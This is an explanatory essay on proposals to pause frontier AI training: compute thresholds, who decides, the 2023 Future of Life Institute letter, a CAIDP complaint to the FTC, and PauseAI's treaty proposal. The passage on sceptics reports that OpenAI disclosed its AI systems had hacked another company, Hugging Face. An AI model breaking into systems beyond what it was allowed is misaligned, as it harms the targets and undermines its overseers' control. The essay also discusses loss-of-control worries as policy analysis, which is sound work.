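# Public proposals to pause AI and the question of who decides whether more capable models may be built

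## What a state decides when it pauses AI training

Proposals to pause AI training call for a halt to building AI models more capable than today's, either for a fixed time or until some stated condition holds. The first widely known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, called for a six-month pause. Campaign groups, researchers, legislators and, lately, some AI companies have since made others. Some call for a pause in the strict sense, meaning a temporary halt, while others call for a prohibition that stays in force until somebody expressly lifts it. Either way, a public authority would decide whether more capable models may be built, a decision that developers now make themselves. A company that voluntarily delays its own model, as several have, keeps that decision and can reverse it.

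### Training runs and their size

The models at issue are general-purpose models, which can hold a conversation or write software on request. Such a model is a very large collection of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the numbers slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The whole computation is called a training run, and models at or near the highest capability of their day are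 called frontier models.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example with the A100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week, which has 604,800 seconds, that comes to

$$312\times10^{12}\times 604{,}800\approx1.9\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

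A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, a figure found in European law and in some pause proposals, would therefore keep about 53,000 of these chips busy for a week at full speed. A rule can limit the total computation in a run, measured in FLOP, or the speed of a machine, measured in FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for AI, mentions proposals that cap a cluster of chips at $10^{20}$ FLOP per second and others that cap a run at $10^{25}$ FLOP. A cluster running at the first limit would reach the second in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

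Nobody can test how dangerous a model is before it exists, though regulators would presumably prefer to measure that directly. A rule can instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate this amount before training starts, and that the firm that owns the chips can confirm it without revealing trade secrets. Training computation also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, under which models trained with more computation make fewer prediction errors, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability.

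The link between training computation and capability is loose and may be getting looser. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so developers can gradually train stronger models within a fixed limit. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would, while fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the computation of pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use. A limit on large pre-training runs would therefore probably affect less of the progress now than in 2023.

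Few organisations can carry out the largest training runs, mainly because of the cost. The same report puts the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *The finances of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI could use computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, which probably had the least of the five developers compared, could use the equivalent of about 615,000. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that wanted to stop a run could therefore go to the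 company that owns the hardware as well as to the developer renting it.

The scarcity applies only to the largest training runs, though. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs at once the size of GPT-4's, the yardstick used in the 2023 letter. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP or more. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$, fifty times as much. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it rises tenfold in less than eighteen months, so a fixed threshold in a statute quickly becomes outdated.

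Outsiders also cannot determine these quantities from a finished product. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's test scores. It tested this method and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Anyone enforcing a threshold would need records from the developer or the owner of the chips.

### Training, internal use and release

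Public debate often conflates three decisions about a model: whether a developer may train it, whether the developer's staff may use it, and whether customers may use it.

Internal use is the least familiar of these. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may work with versions that comply with any request, without the refusals trained into the public product, and may give the model access to company code or let it launch training runs. Outsiders learn of this only if the company chooses to tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". California and New York have since passed laws that explicitly address internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines "extensively", a key word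 for determining when requirements apply. On their reading, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would allow enforcement only when a company releases a system externally.

What a pause prevents depends on the stage at which it applies. If a state forbids only release, the model still exists. Staff can use it, a thief can copy it, and the company can use it to develop the next model, which is why Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment. A halt to training applies before any of this can happen, but it still leaves other AI work alone. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limited the letter's request to training models larger than GPT-4 and exempted other AI research and systems already on the market. The research exemption is large.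 Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

A state must also decide when improving an old model counts as training a new one. The European Commission has set a threshold for this under the EU's AI Act. According to its *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since developers fine-tune the same model many times and measuring afresh each time is impractical. That is a reasonable way to choose which models deserve a closer look, but in a rule meant to halt progress it would let developers keep improving existing models through fine-tuning.

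### Notification, approval and prohibition

A state can attach three main kinds of rule to any of these decisions. The lightest is a duty to notify. *Article 52* of the AI Act, whose current text is on a European Commission page, requires a provider to tell the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's criterion for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. It does not require the provider to wait for permission. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. Meeting the criterion also brings other duties, including testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the duties for the Act's general-purpose category apply from the start of pre-training.

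A duty to obtain approval makes the developer wait. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 account of how the UK's Health and Safety Executive reaches decisions, explains that Britain normally reserves formal licensing for activities that could endanger large numbers of people if badly managed, such as running a nuclear installation or making explosives. It also records an exception. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, public concern led the government to introduce licences for commercial providers of certain adventure activities, even though the consultation paper noted that the historic risk of death was low.

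Under a prohibition, developers cannot apply for a licence. For example, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would unconditionally forbid any training run above $2.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes the treaty in its review of such proposals.

In practice, notification and approval rules differ in their default, which is what happens when the regulator has not decided. Notification lets a training run go ahead while the regulator is still reviewing it, whereas approval makes the developer wait. A delay at an understaffed or deadlocked regulator therefore allows training under notification but blocks it under approval. A proposal that names a deciding body without stating the default is incomplete.

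The burden of proof is a separate matter, and it determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. European law allows training by default but still puts a burden on the developer. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission rejects the arguments if they are not "sufficiently substantiated". That decision affects only which duties apply, whereas in a pause the burden would determine whether the model may be built.

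Writers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and recommends tests that could persuade them and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that can answer hard biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe. If neither danger nor safety can be shown conclusively for the most capable models, requiring the state to prove danger would allow nearly all of them, while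 requiring developers to prove safety would stop nearly all of them.

### Ruling an activity out

Most ordinary safety law takes an activity as given and regulates the precautions. British employers, for example, must do what is "reasonably practicable" to reduce risk. The Health and Safety Executive explains that the key case on the phrase is Edwards v National Coal Board, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and was not asked whether the Board should be mining coal at all.

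HSE's wider framework does cover the other question. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the framework grew out of a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. It sorts risks into three regions, from lowest to highest. "Broadly acceptable" risks usually call for no further action. "Tolerable" risks are those people put up with for the sake of the benefits, provided that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. If a risk is "unacceptable", HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can change it enough to bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The framework is still in use, and in 2025 HSE said it had no intention of changing the principles.

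Pause proposals in effect place some training runs in the top region of HSE's scheme. A framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, another of the drafts in Scholefield and colleagues' review, uses nearly the same vocabulary. It would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. HSE's scheme similarly allows an activity to resume once its risk has fallen.

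It is hard to show that the runs belong there. For familiar hazards, HSE gives upper limits on the annual chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. No comparable death rate exists for frontier training, so advocates of a pause have to rely on the other ground that HSE recognises, that the consequences may be too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". But the same document also warns that strict limits can lead to decisions based on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, causing needless alarm and disproportionate cost. Which of these passages fits AI depends on how seriously one takes the possibility of people losing control of it, and experts disagree about how likely that is. HSE says its boundaries emerge from deliberation and negotiation and reflect what people value, so it matters a great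 deal who takes part in setting them.

Many pause proposals use compute thresholds to decide whether training may go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to settle this, and that compute thresholds should serve only as a first filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends them on the practical grounds that compute is an objective measure and permits early intervention. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but they require a model to test, and by then the developer has already done at least some of the training the pause was meant to prevent.

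### Five questions for every proposal

The proposals differ so much in length and legal form, from an open letter to a bill, that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

1. What would have to stop? The answer may be runs above a compute threshold, work towards a named capability, or internal use and release as well.
2. Who decides, and on what authority? A ministry acting under a statute can give orders. The signatories of a letter can only ask.
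3. What is the default? This covers both what happens while the deciding body is silent and who must prove what to it.
4. What ends the halt? A date is easy to check. A lifting condition, which is whatever must be true before work may resume, can be as vague as "safe", and then somebody has to judge whether the world has met it.
5. What enforces it? Enforcement needs a penalty or some physical means of stopping a run, and it needs verification, meaning checks from outside that a developer or a state is keeping to the limit.

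## The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is a two-page open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), dated 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. FLI is a think tank that has worked on the dangers of powerful technologies since 2014. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. FLI says the other signatories first saw the text when it asked them to sign.

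Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May FLI counted 27,565 signatures. The prominent names it printed that day include three research scientists at DeepMind and the chief executives of smaller AI companies such as Stability AI, but nobody who then ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. A few early signatures were false, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two, in the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI explained that the letter had spread on social media before the planned date, and it tightened its checks. It also acknowledged that some genuine signatories disagreed with parts of the text, so the count is better evidence of widespread worry than of support for any particular rule.

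### Companies first, governments second

The letter's main request was that all AI labs immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key developers. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The companies would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

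That order of events is hard to reconcile with the letter's own reasoning. FLI appeals first to tech leaders, after arguing that decisions such as whether to automate away all jobs, or to develop minds that might eventually replace people, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

Asking companies to pause can reasonably be defended, because a company can stop a training run the same day, while legislation takes months or years. A company that stops also leaves the future of work open for others to settle. In its FAQ, FLI said it believed the companies wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. The letter quotes OpenAI's statement that independent review before training, and limits on the growth of computing power, might "at some point" become important, and FLI said that point had come.

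The defence applies to the decision to stop training, but not to the decision to restart it. Under the letter, the companies would help write the protocols that allow training to resume, and no elected body would vote on whether those protocols were good enough. The outside experts would be a check on the companies, but voters would not have chosen them either, and FLI does not say who would appoint them. Competitive pressure would also continue during the pause. Any company that suspected a rival of training in secret would have a reason to start again, so verification matters, but FLI asked for it without naming anyone to carry it out.

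The letter is even vaguer about the role of governments. It does not say which governments should act, how long they should wait for the companies to pause, what law they should use, or whether their moratorium would also last six months.

### A date and two safety tests

The letter gives three different criteria for ending the halt. The first is that developers should build powerful systems only when there is good reason to expect that the systems will do good and that people can manage the risks. This confidence must be greater for systems with larger potential effects. The second is that the protocols should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The third is a minimum period of six months.

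The second criterion is unclear because the precedent cited for it sets a different kind of standard. In criminal law, "beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how strong the proof must be. The FLI letter claims ample legal precedent in a footnote, citing the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those principles require that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", which describes how much risk is acceptable. A model could therefore meet the OECD's standard but fail FLI's if a regulator found it more likely than not that the model's risk was reasonable but still had serious doubts.

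The three criteria can also give different answers on the same day, as these cases show.

| Situation | By the date | By the protocols | By confidence in the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month four: a planned model meets agreed protocols, and people are confident that it will do good | Wait | Train | Train |
| Month seven: companies and experts have not agreed on any protocols | Train | Wait | Wait |
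| Month seven: a planned model meets the protocols but would probably put millions out of work | Train | Train | Depends on whether people count that effect as positive |

FLI called for a pause of "at least" six months but named nobody to extend it. Training would therefore have resumed by default in month seven, and a company that had promised six months would have kept its promise even if nobody had finished the protocols.

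In the weeks after publication, FLI moved between the two readings. In its FAQ, dated 31 March, it conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". In an April follow-up paper for governments, it described the request as a pause "until they have protocols in place", a condition with no date. Yet FLI had also argued in the FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument fails if the pause lasts until the protocols exist, which might take years. FLI's precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, supports the conditional reading because it ended in rules about which experiments could go ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless developers stop, replied that six months was too little.

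### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

In its FAQ, FLI used training computation to compare a planned model with GPT-4, saying that most researchers considered it a good proxy for power. FLI said a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but did not propose a number. It also described the request as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4. Size is a third measure, separate from power and computation, because a small model trained for a long time can use more computation than a large one needs.

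The threshold would have been hard to state as a number, because OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. FLI's follow-up paper reproduces an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI that GPT-4 took about 700% more computation than the next closest model, Google's Minerva, and 7,000% more than GPT-3, or roughly 8 times and 71 times as much. Only OpenAI knew the true figure, so a rival that wanted to honour the pause could not have been sure whether its next training run would exceed the limit. Governments could have solved this by ordering OpenAI to disclose the figure or by choosing a round number themselves, but a voluntary pause had no such mechanism.

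Setting the limit at GPT-4 would also have affected companies unequally. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objects that the letter was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give other companies, several of which employed signatories, time to improve their own models. FLI's reply about catching up concerned other countries, so it does little to answer this objection. By Cottier's estimate, the developer of the next closest model could have used eight times as much computation as before without passing GPT-4. A cap set at the current leader's level will always hold the leader back most, but this doesn't determine whether the cap would make people safer.

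### What FLI asked of governments

On 12 April FLI followed the letter with a paper addressed to governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) makes seven recommendations, which it offers "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call":

- independent auditing and certification of some AI systems before release
- control over access to large amounts of computing power
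- national AI agencies
- liability for harm caused by AI
- measures to prevent and trace leaks of models
- more public money for safety research
- standards for identifying AI-generated content

None of the seven recommendations is the moratorium that governments were supposed to impose if the companies refused to pause. In the second, which comes closest, FLI wanted governments to make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on "the completion of a comprehensive risk assessment", including a detailed plan for reducing the risks. Governments would monitor data centres. Sellers of chips and cloud computing would check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

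Such a system would put a public authority in a position to stop a run before it started, which the letter had not managed. But the wording does not make clear whether the authority could refuse a run. If a developer only has to complete an assessment, it gets the chips even when the assessment finds a serious danger. If somebody has to approve the assessment, the arrangement is a licence, and FLI would have to say who grants it and by what criteria. The reference to "unauthorised" runs suggests that FLI had a licence in mind.

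The certification scheme is more definite. An accredited auditor would certify a high-risk system only if its developer showed that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclosed the remaining risks it considered tolerable. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the standard is lower than "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the decision comes before release rather than before training. FLI adopted a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek for the national agencies. An agency would define which systems it oversees, for instance by the amount of computation. It would require impact assessments and have the authority to act on the risks it found. FLI hoped that an international body would eventually coordinate these agencies.

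FLI again admitted that governments might not manage all this in six months, but argued that the pause would "hold the moving target still" while they tried. This is probably the best argument for a fixed period, because it assumes only that lawmakers work better when the technology is not changing, and does not require anyone to prove a model safe by September.

### The law as it stood

In 2023 no government had a statute written to impose a moratorium on AI training. FLI noted that the EU's AI Act was still a draft and that the United States had only a voluntary framework for assessing AI risks. American export rules required licences for advanced chips, but only for shipments to certain destinations, so officials could not use them to control domestic training runs. FLI named no existing law under which a government could have imposed the moratorium.

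The most serious attempt to find one came the day after the letter made headlines. On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington research group whose president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, filed a 46-page complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, reported that civil society groups were at the same time calling on European regulators to act.

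The Center for AI and Digital Policy's (CAIDP) *In the matter of OpenAI, Inc* (2023) is based on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. CAIDP took much of its evidence from OpenAI's report on the dangers of GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model could reproduce harmful stereotypes. CAIDP argued that OpenAI released the product knowing this and then tried to disclaim responsibility in its terms of use.

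CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT models, require independent assessment before any future release, and begin writing baseline rules for the whole market. It did not ask for a halt to training, a choice that follows from the statute. CAIDP cited OpenAI's price list to show that the FTC had jurisdiction, but a model still in training has no price and no customers to injure. A lawyer could argue that training already "affects" commerce, or that collecting the training data harms people, but neither argument would easily support an order blocking a model on the grounds that it would be too capable.

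VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-4 violates FTC rules, argues AI policy group* quotes FTC staff writing from the time that supports the same conclusion. Michael Atleson, an attorney at the agency, had advised companies to consider whether they should be making certain AI tools at all, but he called for precautions to be taken before a product "hits the market".

The burden of proof was also the reverse of the one in the letter. The Commission needs "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law before it starts an enforcement action, and if it does nothing, the company can keep selling. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) tried to strengthen its case by citing international AI principles, which it called "established public policies". The Act lets the Commission consider such policies as evidence but not as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, as CAIDP acknowledged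 in a footnote to its complaint.

Nothing visible happened for more than three months. Logan (2023), in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, records that CAIDP filed a supplement on 10 July. In it, the group complained that the FTC had never acknowledged its first filing, according to K-12 Dive, although the agency had confirmed receipt to a reporter in March. Three days later, the Washington Post published a demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI, containing 49 multipart requests. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) summarises its scope as privacy, data security and harm to consumers, including damage to reputations. The FTC asked how OpenAI trained its models and assessed their risks, but did not tell the company to stop anything. It is not clear that CAIDP's complaint prompted the demand.

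The FTC opened a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in 2026, again on the ground of unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency has now demanded documents on safety incidents. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* mentions the 2023 inquiry but gives no outcome.

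Italy came closer to imposing a halt in the spring of 2023. Its data protection authority banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, then lifted the ban once the company had given users more control over how long it kept their data, according to K-12 Dive. The authority had a statute to act under, and it set a specific condition that OpenAI wanted to meet. But it was regulating personal data, and it did not stop OpenAI from training a more capable model elsewhere.

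### Present harms, sceptics and Sam Altman

The first work listed in the letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of ever larger language models. Its listed authors, who include Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, objected strongly to the letter. In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's DAIR Institute, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They supported some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But in the longer version of the statement, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations (DAIR Institute, 2023). They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

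Mitchell put the point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also argued that the letter's priorities served FLI's supporters. According to PC Gamer, FLI's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million.

FLI answered that the two sets of concerns are not mutually exclusive. It listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among harms that need work now, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. This answers the charge of indifference, but the proposed pause would still have done nothing about harm from systems already on the market, because it exempted them all. That matters if lawmakers have time for only one AI measure. The two camps were closer on who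 should decide, since both wanted public rules to bind the companies. CAIDP's complaint drew on both camps, citing the letter alongside "Stochastic Parrots" and asking for a halt at the stage where present harms occur.

Other critics doubted the danger itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House science official, told the Associated Press in May 2023 that the fear of AI systems was "very unfounded" and a distraction. Fortune (2023) later carried his remarks, which were about the general alarm rather than the letter. FLI answered such doubts by saying that it assumed AI could match the best humans at almost any task, perhaps soon. It admitted that this assumption might be wrong, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. For readers who still thought this was hype, FLI cited misuse of existing systems, including a 2022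 study in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to design new biochemical weapons.

Those examples show that AI can be dangerous, but not that the next model after GPT-4 would be. FLI also cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 experts in which nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity. The survey cannot settle the matter, but it makes the worry harder to dismiss as a fringe view. The sceptics' position has weakened since then. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI systems had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. That is far from extinction, but it is no longer fair to call the fear that developers might lose control of their systems "very unfounded".

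OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was right about the text, since the letter gave no measure of power and the FAQ suggested a measure but gave no number. He also agreed with parts of the letter's argument, noting that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months between finishing its training and releasing it, according to Business Insider. But this delayed only the model's release, whereas the letter asked for a pause in training.

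Altman added that OpenAI was not yet training a successor. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) also reported this, and noted in an update that Google DeepMind was developing a new model, Gemini. A pause would therefore have disrupted OpenAI less at that moment than the public argument implied. Outsiders would also have struggled to tell a company that was observing the pause from one that was preparing its next training run.

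On 30 May Altman signed a different statement, from the Center for AI Safety, which said in 22 words that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) remarked that it was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The statement did not need nuance, because it did not ask any company to stop anything.

### After six months

No developer announced a pause in response to the letter, and no government imposed one. On the day of the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified.

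The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for would have ended on 22 September. In the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), its president, Max Tegmark, warned that "the ongoing arms race risks global disaster". He called for a global effort coordinated between countries, and asked that every concerned party have a full seat at the AI summit in Britain that autumn. He did not set the companies a new deadline.

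Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a signatory, complained that there had been much talk and too little action. "No new laws have passed," he said. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wanted leaders to have the technical and legal means to halt development when it became dangerous, but said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The letter had told governments to step in if the companies would not, so Aguirre was in effect admitting that this fallback had never been available.

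FLI could point to a stronger draft law in the EU, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings called by the White House as signs of progress. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who signed the letter, said he had supported it to make experts' fears known and to see how the public responded, and he considered it a great success by that measure. FLI may well have helped to cause these events, but political interest would probably have surged after the release of GPT-4 anyway, and nobody can say how much of it the letter produced.

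By September FLI was highlighting different recommendations, which were to register large accumulations of computing power, establish a rigorous auditing process, and require licences for releasing powerful systems. Developers would receive a licence only after proving their system safe, secure and ethical. None of these recommendations was a temporary halt to training. FLI again called for stopping development in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which set conditions for lifting the ban but no end date.

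## PauseAI's demand for an international body that approves training runs

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI models. According to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. In *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, the group describes a pause "of indeterminate length" and rejects the letter's formula, "for at least 6 months".

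PauseAI is a small organisation. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, report that it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and has groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause a means rather than an end, and say they organise around it because a movement needs one clear demand. They add that PauseAI doesn't typically write policy. That helps explain why its proposal is under a thousand words long and leaves open much that a treaty would have to settle. Meindertsma did co-write a longer treatment of enforcement, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

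### From unanimous signature to a coalition veto

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times, and the largest changes concern which states can say no.

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", under a treaty that all UN member states would need to sign. Read literally, this requirement would have let any of the 193 member states block the pause by refusing to sign, including those with no AI industry.

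Four months later, PauseAI (2025) complained that three international summits on AI safety had produced nothing binding, and that ordinary treaty-making was slow and "prone to vetoes". It called for a new process that no single country could veto, but it also described the involvement of the United States and China as "crucial". These two positions are hard to combine, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. If the new process produced a treaty that either country refused to join, that country's companies could carry on training, and a pause that depends on both countries would fail.

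The April 2026 version of the proposal would also let a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" block the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one (PauseAI, 2026). The coalition could object to details such as the system's instructions or the values its developers instil in it. How often states could use this veto depends on how large the coalition must be. Unlike a vote of approval, a veto lets deployment go ahead if too few states object.

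The veto applies to deployment, so states can use it only after someone has trained the superhuman system. States that also want to prevent the system's theft or internal use need a say before training starts, and under PauseAI's proposal that would depend on a new international agency.

### What the agency would approve

In the 2024 and 2025 versions, this agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would approve new training runs above a certain size, approve deployments separately after testing, and hold periodic meetings on the progress of safety research. PauseAI suggests setting the size threshold at one billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

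A stricter rule would apply above a much higher limit. A general model would exceed that limit if it had more than $10^{12}$ parameters, used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in training, or was more capable than a stated benchmark. In 2024 that benchmark was GPT-4. In 2025 PauseAI replaced it with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the change kept the capability limit at the same level but gave regulators a score they could measure.

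| Planned general model | May the developer train it? |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 billion parameters | Yes, without approval |
| Larger, but below all three higher limits | Only with the agency's approval |
| Above any one of the higher limits | Only if somebody can guarantee its safety |

The lower limit is very low. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token of training text, a token being a word or part of one. Developers who want to use limited computation efficiently often train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with one billion parameters, that gives

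$$6\times10^{9}\times(20\times10^{9})=1.2\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A single A100 chip running at full speed would finish a training run at this threshold in less than five days, so the agency would have to rule on runs that a student could do on one rented machine. PauseAI offers the threshold only as an example, and a real agency would probably choose a higher one.

By the same rule of thumb, a model reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP at about 290 billion parameters, well short of a trillion, so models would usually reach the computation limit first. The parameter limit would matter mainly for models that use only some of their parameters on each token and so need less computation than their size suggests.

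PauseAI says it does not want to stop narrow systems such as image classifiers for medical diagnosis. It deliberately leaves "narrow" undefined because a very powerful narrow model might pick up general abilities. For instance, a video model good enough to make a film about an AI planning a takeover would have to represent the plan. PauseAI relies on the three limits instead, since most narrow models are small.

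To detect forbidden runs, PauseAI would track the chips used for training, reward whistleblowers, monitor energy use and gather financial intelligence. Inspectors would visit data centres, chip factories and developers. PauseAI argues that this is feasible because few companies make the chips and a large cluster is hard to hide.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, note that Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had both proposed an AI agency similar to the IAEA, but they object that AI and nuclear technology are very different. The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators decide whether to license reactors. PauseAI's agency would both inspect and license, so states would give up more authority to it than they have to the IAEA.

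PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough against a country that breaks the treaty, but that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases". It does not say who would order the intervention. Under the UN Charter, only the Security Council can authorise force other than in self-defence, and PauseAI has held protests in London urging the Council to impose a pause. But the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most, are permanent members and can veto its resolutions. Either could therefore block military enforcement of the treaty, even though PauseAI wanted a treaty-making process that no single country could veto.

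### A limit that existing models have passed

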